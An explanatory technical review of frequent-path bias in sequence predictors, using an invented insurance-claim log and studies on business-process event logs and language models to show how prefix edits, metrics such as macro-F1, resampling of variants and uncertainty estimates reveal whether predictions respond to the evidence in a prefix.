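# How Sequence Predictors Respond to Edited Input Prefixes and Favour Common Continuations

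## What a sequence predictor does with its prefix, and how edits test it

A sequence predictor is a neural model trained to give probabilities for the next item in a sequence, given the items before it. The items can be words, the word fragments called tokens that language models use, or events, such as the steps of an insurance claim, the turns of a taxi or one customer's purchases. The prefix is everything the model receives before it starts predicting, such as a half-finished claim, a typed question or a page of reasoning. The continuation is the items it predicts or generates from there.

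Training data for sequence predictors are lopsided. Most claims take one of a few routes through the office, and most questions that open like a famous riddle turn out to be that riddle. A predictor can therefore score well by giving the common continuation almost everywhere, even after prefixes that call for a rare one. A predictor has frequent-path bias when it gives the common continuation more probability than the prefix warrants. Ordinary test scores hide this bias because the test data are lopsided in the same way. To look for it, researchers edit the prefix by inserting, deleting, swapping, substituting or rewording something, then check whether the prediction changes when it should and only then.

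### Next-item prediction

Research on business processes has tidy notation for this task. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) defines an event as an activity label, a timestamp and perhaps further attributes, and a case (one claim, one order) as a list of events in order of time. The prefix of length k is the first k events, and the task is to predict the activity label of event k + 1. The same definitions work for text, with tokens in place of events. In both settings, the model computes p(next | prefix), the probability of each possible next item given the prefix.

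Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. So predicting one item at a time does not in itself limit what a model can represent, as Bachmann and Nagarajan note in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Training may not lead the model to learn everything it can represent.

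An invented log contains 1,000 insurance claims. In 950 cases, the claim arrives (A), a clerk makes a routine check (B), a letter goes out (C) and the company pays (D). In the other 50, the claim arrives (A), a fraud alert goes off (X), a letter goes out (C) and an investigation opens (E). Each distinct order of activities is a variant, so this log has two, A-B-C-D and A-X-C-E. The second event determines the last, so the right prediction is always D after A-B-C and E after A-X-C.

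Training usually works by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the sum of log p(true next item | true prefix) over the training data. Suppose a model uses only the last event, C. Its best prediction is 0.95 for D and 0.05 for E, which gives an average loss of about 0.20 nats per case at that step (a nat is the unit of surprise in natural logarithms). A model that also uses the second event can reduce that loss to zero, so maximum likelihood favours using the X, but only modestly. If the two variants were equally common, using it would reduce the loss by 0.69 nats.

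The count baseline is a cruder predictor that uses no neural network. It outputs the item that most often followed the prefix's last item in the training data, so after C it always outputs D. It is right in 950 of 1,000 cases (95%) but never predicts an investigation.

Macro-F1 exposes this because it counts a rare answer as much as a common one. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for all possible answers. The F1 for an answer is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that answer that are correct) and recall (the share of its true occurrences that the model predicted). For D, precision is 0.95 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.974. F1 for E is zero, so macro-F1 is about 0.49. Weytjens and Weber report macro-F1 beside accuracy for this reason. They need both measures because the count baseline came close to far larger neural networks on most of their seven real logs.

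In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that the name "macro F1" is used for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Both give 0.487 on the insurance log, but elsewhere they can differ by as much as 0.5 and even rank models differently. An advantage of averaging the F1 scores is that, unlike the harmonic version, the result can be broken down into one score per class, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

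### When the common answer is justified

Favouring the common continuation is often correct. After the prefix A alone, nothing distinguishes a routine claim from a suspicious one, so a model that gives B a probability of 0.95 is correct. If a damaged record is missing its second event, 0.95 is also the correct probability for D. Both estimates are justified base rates. After A-X-C, however, the correct probability for D is zero. Any probability the model gives D there is frequent-path bias, and 0.95 would be a serious error.

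Bayes' rule says how much evidence it takes to overcome the base rate. Let r stand for whatever information about the second event survives in the network's internal state by the time it computes the prediction. Then

p(E | r) / p(D | r) = (1/19) × p(r | X) / p(r | B)

The 1/19 comes from the log, where D-cases outnumber E-cases by 19 to 1. E is therefore more likely than D only if the surviving information favours X over B by more than 19 to 1. If the internal state registers the second event correctly 90% of the time, an apparent X favours E by only 9 to 1, and D is still more likely, with a probability of 0.68. At 95% accuracy D and E are equally likely, and at 99% E has a probability of 0.84. The common cases don't reveal this problem, because even at 90% accuracy an apparent B gives D a probability above 0.99.

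Engineers once built this calculation into their systems explicitly. *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* describes speech recognisers that multiplied the prior probability of a sentence by the probability of the recorded sound given that sentence. The prior was called the "language model". A modern network has no separate component for the prior, so Bayes' rule describes its behaviour rather than its mechanism, but the description is still useful. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses the statistics of next-word prediction to predict that language models will be sensitive to the probability of the answer even on deterministic tasks, where the input fully determines the answer.

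When a model outputs D after A-X-C, D may be the better bet given what its internal state retained. That justifies the output if the prefix itself is ambiguous, as in a blurred scan, but not if the record plainly contains an X, because the ambiguity then comes from the network. Alternatively, the network may register the X well enough but overweight the common ending, as though the odds were 200 to 1. One edited case cannot distinguish weak registration from an exaggerated prior. Retraining on a log with 500 cases of each variant would help, because at even odds, registering the X with 90% reliability is ample to favour the correct ending.

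LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested whether trained models give rare sequences too little probability. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and used it to define an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the models' estimates with the true probabilities on 500,000 new sentences. The models underestimated the probability of the new sentences, especially the rarest. More training data reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

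However, LeBrun and colleagues found that the models overestimated the probability of garbled text, not of the most common sentences. So a low probability for a rare but correct continuation is not evidence of frequent-path bias unless the missing probability went to a more common continuation.

### From one prediction to a whole continuation

During training, the model always predicts from a true prefix taken from the data, even if its own earlier predictions would have been wrong (teacher forcing). In use, it often has to generate many items in a row, so it picks an item, appends it to the prefix, and predicts again from the result. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes this mismatch between training on true prefixes and evaluation on the model's own prefixes, where only the final token is kept.

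A model trained on the insurance log can go wrong if it uses only the last event. When it samples each next event in proportion to its probability, it goes from A to B and from C to D each 95% of the time, matching the training frequencies at both steps. But in 1,000 generated cases, about 48 will run A-X-C-D and another 48 A-B-C-E, orders that never occur in the data. If it always picks the most probable event instead, all 1,000 cases will run A-B-C-D.

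A standard argument turns this into a forecast of doom. If each token has an independent probability ε of being wrong, the probability that L tokens are all right is (1 − ε)^L. With ε at just 0.01, the chance of at least one error passes 0.86 within 200 tokens, in Bachmann and Nagarajan's illustration. But the formula assumes that all tokens are equally risky and that errors are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a small share of tokens, around 9% in one measurement they cite, depends much on distant context. The rest follow easily from their neighbours, as C does in the log whatever came before it. They would replace the formula with

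P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k of the n tokens are decisive ones with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate e_non. If k grows slowly with length, so does the risk. They concede that nobody has yet measured all three quantities together on one benchmark, so this is a plausible form and not a fitted curve. How much the mismatch matters also seems to depend on the medium. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss when a model generates audio from its own outputs, while citing evidence that the effect on text may be small.

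Errors can also make later errors more likely, so accuracy can fall faster than the simple formula predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with integers, then gave them one word per turn and asked for the running sum. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in that test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the prefix so that a chosen share of the past answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. The type of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter that only ever adds one stays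 accurate where the running sum fails.

A language model can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and this reasoning becomes part of the prefix from which the answer follows. Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write extended reasoning first, typically after further training that rewards correct results. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking mode on kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that the reward-based training may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the prefix, or that dropping the reasoning from earlier turns may help, but they do not decide between these explanations.

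True prefixes may also make some predictions too easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs, which have several arms running out from a centre. The model receives all the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal, and has to write out the arm that ends at the goal. Only the first step takes any planning. After that, the model can find each node by looking up a single link from the previous node, which in training is always the true one. Almost all the training signal therefore goes into the lookup, and the model is left guessing which arm to take. Two quite different network designs failed in this way, even on the type of graph they had trained on.

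Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs of only nine nodes, then removed it with modest changes that kept next-token training. One change was to mask or randomly replace some of the earlier nodes during training, which is a form of training on edited prefixes. The changes worked less well as the graphs grew, but they show that next-token training does not make the failure inevitable. The failure resembles frequent-path bias in that the prediction depends on little besides the last item, but it is not an instance of that bias, because no answer in this task is more frequent than another.

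### Two kinds of edit

An answer-changing edit changes the correct continuation of a prefix. For example, replacing B with X in the prefix A-B-C changes the correct continuation from D to E. An answer-preserving edit, such as rewording "routine check" as "standard check", leaves the correct continuation at D. How large the edit looks does not affect which kind it is. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same criterion for answer-preserving edits, and also requires that they not remove information needed to answer.

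The table compares three imaginary predictors on the insurance log. "Exact match" outputs D if the prefix is identical to the common one, and E otherwise.

| Predictor | Accuracy on the log | B replaced by X | B reworded | Edits that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count baseline | 95% | D, wrong | D, right | 0 of 2 |
| Exact match | 100% | E, right | E, wrong | 2 of 2 |
| Uses the meaning of the second event | 100% | E, right | D, right | 1 of 2 |

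Accuracy on the log does not distinguish exact match from the predictor that works. Testing with only one kind of edit is not enough either, because each of the bad predictors passes one of the two tests perfectly. A sensitivity score that counts changed predictions puts the good predictor in the middle, as it would a predictor that changed its output at random half the time. Sensitivity is good after an answer-changing edit and bad after an answer-preserving one, so the score means little unless we know which kind of edit produced it.

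Tests that use answer-preserving edits are easier to make because the old answer key still applies. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, tested both answer-preserving and answer-changing edits, but it could test answer-changing edits only on the few datasets that already had suitable contrast sets. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) had proposed these sets, in which the makers of a dataset slightly alter their own test items, usually so that the right answer changes, without consulting any model's output. Models did much worse on the altered items than on the originals.

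Testing only for stability can do harm if developers then train models for it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied image classifiers that were built to recognise digits despite small changes to the pixels. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same output on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. The researchers made changes within that limit that led people to see a different digit, so the classifier's output should have changed too. It agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

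A language-model experiment shows the same gap on matched examples. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained small models on puzzles where the task is to find which of two candidates can be reached by following a chain of stated links. The models worked through intermediate steps in internal numerical states rather than written text. The researchers changed links so that the other candidate became the right answer, and confirmed each switch with a search algorithm. During one stretch of training, accuracy on the unedited puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correctly solved puzzles on which the model switched to the new right answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

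Late in training, Jin and colleagues compared both kinds of edit on the same 345 examples. Accuracy was 96.81% after answer-preserving edits and 20.87% after answer-changing ones. Choosing randomly between the two candidate answers would have given about 50%. So the model mostly kept its old answer, which was still correct after answer-preserving edits, and was not confused by editing alone.

### Measuring the response

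The simplest measure is whether the top prediction changes. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how much the probabilities change. Suppose that after X replaces B, one model lowers the probability of D from 0.99 to 0.60, and another lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49. Only the second model changes its top prediction, though the first responded far more strongly.

A distance between the two predicted distributions detects this. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here gives 0.39 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. It can also be summed along a sequence. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) sums the divergence between a large model and a small one trained to imitate it, once along true prefixes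 and once along the small model's own, and finds that the gap between the sums widens with length. A distance can be the same whether probability moves from D to the correct E or from D to an irrelevant event, so researchers should also report the probability of the correct continuation.

A small difference at one step can still grow large over a whole continuation. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made small perturbations at different points in a model's training and then continued the training. After a perturbation at the more sensitive of two such points, 87% of benchmark answers stayed the same, but every generated text changed. An early token had flipped, so the model predicted the rest of the text from a different prefix.

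Averages hide things in another way. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, edited logic problems by changing operators such as "or" and "not", with a solver to confirm whether each edit kept or changed the answer. For the answer-preserving edits they compute a flip rate:

flip rate = (wrong → right + right → wrong) / all edited problems

On one set of problems, the first edit changed the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by less than one point. The flip rate was 16%, but gains and losses nearly cancelled.

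For answer-changing edits, Thatikonda and colleagues count how often the model still gives the original answer. On the same problem set, the rate ranged from 16% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 42% for Llama 3 8B, with the large Gemma at 28%. Some of these cases are probably ordinary failures, since a model that cannot solve the edited problem will sometimes give the old answer by accident. The researchers suspect ordinary failure in Qwen3, which lost about as much accuracy as the large Gemma but gave the old answer less often. Jin and colleagues use a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which is the share of pairs on which the model is right both before and after the edit. The count baseline scores zero on this measure when tested on A-B-C and A-X-C.

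Finally, one can measure accuracy separately for common and rare variants. The count baseline's 95% then splits into 100% on the common variant and 0% on the rare one. Macro-F1 is similar but groups cases by their answer, so a rare path that ended in D would be hidden among the 950 common cases.

### New mixtures, unseen paths, changed rules

Edits matter because a predictor in use receives sequences that differ from its training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines this distribution shift as p_train ≠ p_test. Knowing what has shifted helps us judge a predictor, and the insurance log can shift in three ways.

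The proportions of the two variants can change while their paths and endings stay the same. If fraud alerts rise until each variant makes up half the cases, the count baseline's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, while a model that uses the second event stays as accurate as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the pure form of this change prior probability shift, in which the frequencies of the answers change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs for each answer does not, q(x | y) = p(x | y).

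A model may also be given a path that its training data never contained, such as A-X-B-C, where a routine check follows the fraud alert. This is called covariate shift if the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the rule from input to answer stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives the matching definitions for whole input and output sequences. We can't tell from the log which rule is correct, because "an alert anywhere means an investigation" and "the event just before the letter decides" both fit all 1,000 training cases but disagree about A-X-B-C. A fair test on unseen paths therefore needs a correct answer from outside the data, either from the company's procedures or, when researchers force a navigation model onto a detour, from the street map.

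The rule can also change. Suppose the company decides to pay flagged claims, so that A-X-C now leads to D. This is concept shift, where q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). A model that had learned the old rule now gets every flagged claim wrong, unless the prefix indicates the new policy. The count baseline's accuracy rises to 100% because it never used the alert.

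## Business records: counting the last step against neural networks

Many organisations keep event logs much like the invented insurance log. Software adds an event whenever, for example, a clerk approves a loan or a nurse takes a blood sample. Public logs cover processes such as loan applications at a Dutch bank, the treatment of sepsis patients in a hospital and support tickets at an Italian software company. Researchers train sequence predictors on these logs to forecast the next activity in an unfinished case, so that staff can act before the case misses a deadline or breaks a rule.

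Some logs are far more repetitive than others. Fani Sani, Vazifehdoostirani and colleagues (2023) used a road-traffic log with 150,370 cases but only 231 variants, and a hospital log with 1,050 cases and 846 variants. A variant here is a distinct sequence of activities. Käppel, Jablonski and Schönig (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs*, give an example in which one case runs A-T-W and two run A-T-C, which makes two variants. If variants also depend on which employee did each step, the two A-T-C cases differ and the log has three variants.

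### Seven logs and how repetitive they are

In June 2026, Weytjens and Weber compared the count baseline with neural networks on seven logs from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge, a competition whose logs most researchers in the field use. The number in each log's name is the year. The three logs from 2020 concern travel: prepaid costs (PTC), permits (TPD) and requests for payment (RFP).

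The smallest networks were LSTMs, with 40,000 to 1.1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An LSTM processes events in order and updates a running summary after each one. In a Transformer, each position can draw directly on every earlier one instead of relying on such a summary. Weytjens and Weber trained small Transformers from scratch, with 100,000 to 85 million parameters. They also fine-tuned language models already trained on large amounts of text, from a 39-million-parameter GPT-2 to a Qwen-3 model with 4 billion. They replaced the layers that handle word fragments with new ones for activities, so these models received activity codes and no English. All the networks received the whole prefix, along with the employee or other resource involved and the time elapsed, while the count baseline received only the last activity.

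| Log | Cases | Activities | Prefixes | Distinct prefixes | Share of ten commonest | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI12 | 9,487 | 37 | 173,498 | 37,060 | 24% | 0.40 |
| BPI15 | 4,411 | 324 | 201,243 | 168,344 | 5% | 0.25 |
| BPI17 | 29,306 | 63 | 1,100,691 | 246,844 | 14% | 0.32 |
| BPI19 | 156,072 | 41 | 914,988 | 40,058 | 59% | 0.75 |
| BPI20 PTC | 1,791 | 30 | 15,730 | 940 | 45% | 0.47 |
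| BPI20 TPD | 6,847 | 52 | 83,620 | 13,134 | 28% | 0.58 |
| BPI20 RFP | 5,701 | 18 | 30,153 | 245 | 78% | 0.49 |

In the request-for-payment log, the ten most common prefixes make up 78.39% of all prefixes, so a predictor that memorised one answer for each of those ten could answer for more than three quarters of the prefixes in the log. In BPI15, the ten most common make up only 4.65%, and each distinct prefix occurs just 1.2 times on average.

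The last column measures how much doubt about the next activity remains once the whole prefix is known:

H = −Σ P(prefix) Σ P(activity | prefix) log₂ P(activity | prefix)

The inner sum runs over activities and gives the uncertainty after one prefix. The outer sum averages this over all prefixes, weighted by how often each occurs. In the insurance log, only the prefix A leaves any uncertainty, about 0.29 bits. It makes up a third of the prefixes that have a next event, so H is about 0.10 bits.

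BPI15 has the lowest entropy of the seven datasets largely because its prefixes hardly ever repeat. A prefix that occurs once has only one recorded continuation, so it contributes zero entropy however unpredictable the process was. The counts in the table imply that at least 135,000 of BPI15's distinct prefixes occur exactly once, and these account for two thirds of all its prefixes. Weytjens and Weber take low entropy to mean that the next activity is highly predictable, but that reading is doubtful for BPI15.

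The entropy for whole prefixes also doesn't show how much accuracy in prediction depends on events before the last activity, which is the most important comparison for the count baseline. In the insurance log, when only the last activity is known, the next one is uncertain after C as well as after A, and the average entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.19 bits. The earlier events therefore remove about half the uncertainty. The same comparison could be made for the real logs, but Weytjens and Weber report only the entropy for whole prefixes.

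### Results by log

On average, the fine-tuned language models beat counting on only two logs, BPI12 and BPI17. On both, their gain was larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

Every method performed poorly on BPI15, which Weytjens and Weber attribute to the log's 324 activities. On BPI19, accuracy was high but macro-F1 was very low, because the models learned the dominant activities but not the rare ones.

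On the three travel logs, counting did so well that the networks had little room to improve on it. Weytjens and Weber attribute this to the small number of activities and the concentration of the data in a few prefixes. That explanation fits the request-for-payment log, but it fits the travel-permit log less well. The travel-permit log has 52 activities, and its ten most common prefixes make up 28% of the total. BPI12 has fewer activities and a similar share, 24%, yet the language models outperformed counting there. Something else must contribute, perhaps the amount of training data, since BPI12 has twice as many prefixes.

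Size and prior training on text did not help consistently either. The 4-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over models a hundredth its size, and small Transformers trained from scratch often beat both the language models and the count baseline. The language models were more accurate than the LSTMs overall, but had a significantly better macro-F1 only on BPI12. Counting took one or two seconds per log, while the Qwen-3 models took between 4 minutes and nearly 5 hours. Weytjens and Weber suspect that what a model learns from text does not carry over once its vocabulary has been replaced with activity codes. They tested language models only up to 4 billion parameters and trained only one Transformer design from scratch.

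### What similar scores leave open

Similar scores do not establish that the networks, too, ignore everything except the last activity. Two predictors that are each right on 80% of prefixes may fail on the same 20%, or on entirely different ones and so disagree on 40%. A network may also use the whole prefix and be no more accurate, because in some processes the last activity contains all the useful information. Accuracy also stays the same if a network lowers the probability of D after a fraud alert but still ranks it first.

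Small differences in accuracy can also hide the fact that the count baseline fails on every investigation. Over all three predictions in each insurance case, it is right 96.7% of the time, while the best possible predictor is right 98.3% of the time, because nobody can predict a fraud alert from A alone.

Weytjens and Weber edited no prefixes, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. As they point out, the macro-F1 gains suggest that the networks handle rare activities better than counting does. Counting struggles with rare activities because it can only predict an activity that is the most common successor of some other activity, so all other activities get an F1 of zero.

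But the better predictions of rare activities may not come from the earlier activities. BPI12 and BPI17 are the only logs for which the networks also received an amount of money, and they are the two on which the language models won. If large loans go through different steps from small ones, the amount alone could explain some of the gain. Removing the amount or swapping it between cases would be an easy way to check this.

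Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Promoting Simple Agents* by giving every predictor only the activities. They compared networks that received the full history with a predictor that counts what followed the last four activities.

| Log | Counting, last four activities | LSTM, full history | Transformer, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 62.46% | 64.91% | 62.86% |
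| BPI12 | 84.83% | 85.87% | 85.78% |
| BPI13 | 72.61% | 73.89% | 73.69% |
| BPI17 | 86.99% | 88.42% | 88.40% |
| BPI18 | 71.90% | 82.07% | 79.91% |

The LSTM's lead is between one and two and a half points on four of the logs, and ten points on BPI18. An LSTM that received only the last four activities scored 69.51% on BPI18, below counting, so the lead there must come from earlier activities. At least one network on one real log therefore depends heavily on the earlier part of the prefix, which rules out the general claim that such networks use only the end of the prefix.

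However, a network with the full history may not use it well. Bollig and colleagues also generated sequences that repeat A-A-A-B-B-B, in which the last three activities determine the next one. Counting over the last four activities reached 99.95% accuracy, as did an LSTM limited to the same four. The LSTM with the full history, about 2,000 events per sequence, scored 50%, which is chance level.

Counting over very long histories fails for a different reason. On patterns with some randomness, Bollig and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed once the histories grew too long, because each exact history appeared too few times in training to give a reliable count. With more training data, the collapse came at longer histories. A network can in principle avoid this problem by treating similar histories alike.

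Ordinary tests seldom require this, because most of their prefixes also appear in the training data. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) checked how many test prefixes in five commonly used logs matched a training prefix activity for activity. The share was above 80% in every log and close to 100% in two. Splitting a log by date does not prevent this overlap, since a prefix that is common one year was usually common the year before.

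Abb and colleagues then built a baseline that looks up the whole prefix and predicts its most common continuation. If the prefix is new, the baseline uses only the last activity. They also computed an accuracy limit, the score of a predictor that knows the most common continuation of every prefix in the test data. In the two most repetitive logs, the baseline matched a modern neural network, and both almost reached the limit. In the others, the network was a few points ahead, but they could not tell whether it handled new prefixes better or benefited from extra information, such as the resource involved. Such scores are of little use for judging how a predictor handles unfamiliar prefixes. To test that, researchers have to withhold variants from training or edit the logs.

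### Common activities and rare ones

If tests consist mostly of familiar routes, a network should need very few training cases to do well. Käppel and colleagues tested this by discarding 20% to 99% of the training cases in five logs, at random or oldest first, while keeping the test cases fixed. They used an LSTM and a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of the sequence.

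Only the most severe cuts to the training data lowered accuracy much. On the software company's support tickets, the LSTM's accuracy was 0.74 with all the training data and 0.72 with a random 1% of it, about 32 cases. On BPI12, a cut of 95% left about 335 cases and lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.84. Removing old cases sometimes raised accuracy. On one of the BPI15 logs, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 after a 60% cut, possibly because the process had changed and the old cases were misleading.

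Thirty-two cases can't contain many rare routes, so if a model trained on so few still scores well, its score must mostly reflect the common ones. When Käppel and colleagues looked at activities separately, they found that every model, even those trained on all the data, predicted frequent activities well and rare ones poorly. The models almost never predicted rare variants correctly, because they treated them as standard cases.

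Some of these errors may not come from frequent-path bias, because a rare case often begins just like a common one. Käppel and colleagues do not separate predictions made before the two diverge from those made afterwards, so we can see from their results where the errors occur, but not how many were avoidable.

Reporting one average per log makes this hard to see. Ketykó, Mannhardt and colleagues (2021), in *What Averages Do Not Tell*, compared seven network designs on predicting the entire remainder of a case and concluded that models need to perform consistently over all prefixes as well as have good averages.

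### Changing the mix of variants

An obvious remedy is to train on a more balanced mix. Fani Sani and colleagues tried several ways of thinning out a log, although their aim was to speed up training. One keeps a fixed fraction of each variant, which leaves the proportions roughly unchanged. Another keeps a single case per variant, so a route taken 50,000 times counts the same as one taken once. A third keeps log₁₀ n cases of a variant that occurs n times, rounded up, which shrinks the differences but drops variants that occur only once. They kept the original mix in the test data.

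The effect is clearest in the road-traffic log, because a few of its variants are extremely common. The table gives the LSTM's scores as fractions of its scores with the full training data. The case counts are calculated from the reported reduction in size.

| Training data | Cases, approximately | Relative accuracy | Relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 120,300 | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth of each variant | 12,200 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
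| log₁₀ n cases of each variant | 120 | 0.965 | 0.786 |
| One case of each variant | 220 | 0.943 | 0.637 |

Sampling all variants equally was the worst option on both measures, even on F1, which Fani Sani and colleagues chose because it suits imbalanced data. A lack of data cannot fully explain this, since the logarithmic sample was even smaller and did better. The difference in size between the two samples implies that at least 100 of the 220 cases in the equal sample, almost half, came from variants that each occurred only once in about 120,000 cases.

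In the insurance log, equalising the variants hurts because it removes the justified base rate along with the bias. A model trained on one case of each variant learns that investigations follow fraud alerts, and no imbalance biases it towards D. But it also learns that fraud alerts and routine checks are equally likely after A, when routine checks are actually 19 times as likely.

On the hospital log, keeping one case per variant did not lower F1 (relative F1 was 1.009), because most variants already had only one case. The logarithmic rule discarded all of these single-case variants, and F1 fell to 0.273 of its original value.

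These ratios compare results within one study, which is the safest comparison to make. The LSTM's accuracy on the full hospital log is 0.957, while Bollig and colleagues report 0.65 for theirs. The gap is so large that the two studies probably measure different things. Fani Sani and colleagues give no separate scores for rare variants, so the equal sample may have improved predictions for those variants while making the others worse.

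### How certain is the forecast?

Errors on rare cases would matter less if the predictor were less confident whenever it was likely to be wrong. Most models for business processes give no measure of confidence. Yuan, Grigori and van der Aa (2026) complain in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* that these models output only one next activity and one remaining time.

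A forecast can be uncertain because the process is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the network has had too little data (epistemic uncertainty). For example, chance may partly determine whether a repaired part passes inspection, and more records would not change that. More records would help if the network has had records of only two parts of that type.

Kunkler, Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma (2025), in *Probabilistic Suffix Prediction of Business Processes*, account for both when they predict how a case will end. They use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training, to stop it from relying too much on any one part. They leave dropout on during prediction, at a 10% rate, and run the same prefix 1,000 times, so each run in effect uses a slightly different network. The networks' predictions should differ more where the training data are thin than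 where the data settle the answer.

To capture randomness, the network also predicts how far off its own forecasts will be. For a quantity such as elapsed time, it outputs a mean ŷ and a variance σ², and training minimises

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true value. A large σ² softens the penalty for an error, but the second term makes it costly to predict a large σ² everywhere. The network therefore does best if σ² matches the typical size of its squared errors on similar prefixes.

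The two sources of uncertainty add up:

total variance = variance of the runs' means + mean of the runs' variances

Suppose the average probability of D after some prefix is 0.5. If every run gives 0.5, all of the variance (0.25) is randomness in the outcome. If half the runs give 0.1 and the other half 0.9, then 0.16 of the 0.25 comes from differences between runs, which points to a lack of data. Collecting more cases would be worthwhile only in the second situation.

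Kunkler and colleagues report the two kinds of uncertainty together. In each run they apply dropout and sample one event after another until the network produces an end-of-case symbol, so the 1,000 resulting endings reflect both.

Sampling many endings helps even when only one forecast is needed. On BPI17, choosing the most likely event at each step misjudged the number of remaining events by 41 on average, while the mean length of the sampled endings was off by only 11. Many of the endings built from the most likely events ran past 50 events, which loops would produce. If a case repeats a step with probability 0.6 and ends with probability 0.4, always choosing the more likely option repeats the step forever, while random sampling repeats it 1.5 times on average.

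The estimates are well calibrated if a 75% interval contains the true value 75% of the time. The table shows how often Kunkler and colleagues' intervals contained the true value on three real logs and an artificial log of a repair shop.

| Log | Forecast | 50% interval | 75% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Remaining events | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| Support tickets | Remaining time | 65% | 84% | 98% |
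| Sepsis | Remaining events | 37% | 55% | 80% |
| Sepsis | Remaining time | 64% | 77% | 85% |
| BPI17 | Remaining events | 47% | 75% | 99% |
| BPI17 | Remaining time | 47% | 57% | 94% |
| Repair shop | Remaining events | 88% | 91% | 98% |
| Repair shop | Remaining time | 45% | 69% | 96% |

The intervals for the support tickets are too wide, perhaps partly because these cases average fewer than five events, so even an interval of one or two whole numbers covers most outcomes. But on Sepsis, the intervals for remaining events are much too narrow. A simpler LSTM that only samples from its predicted probabilities did far worse on BPI17, where its 95% intervals contained the true number of remaining events 4% of the time.

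Mustroph, Kunkler and Rinderle-Ma (2025) checked the remaining times in another way in *An Uncertainty-Aware ED-LSTM for Probabilistic Suffix Prediction*, a longer report on the same method. For each prefix, they computed the share of sampled times that fell at or below the true one. If the predictions are well calibrated, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. The spread was fairly even for the support tickets in the best of three configurations. For Sepsis, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, meaning the true times fell outside the predicted range too often. For BPI17, they were skewed to one side.

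Yuan and colleagues report that their model's remaining-time predictions were the best calibrated of all the methods they compared on ten logs. The model predicts a full distribution for the time to the next event and allows for events with identical timestamps, which make up as much as 46% of a log. However, it has no end-of-case symbol, so the researchers give it the true number of remaining events when it generates the rest of a case. That number is unknown while a case is in progress, and the calibration would probably be worse without it.

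Even imperfect estimates can help with rare cases. *Mind the Long Tail* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution of completion times and passes its uncertainty to a second model, which flags likely delays. On the prepaid-travel log, the baseline flagged 1 of 175 badly delayed cases, while the uncertainty-aware model flagged 132. The practical value of the uncertainty-aware model also depends on how many ordinary cases it flags by mistake.

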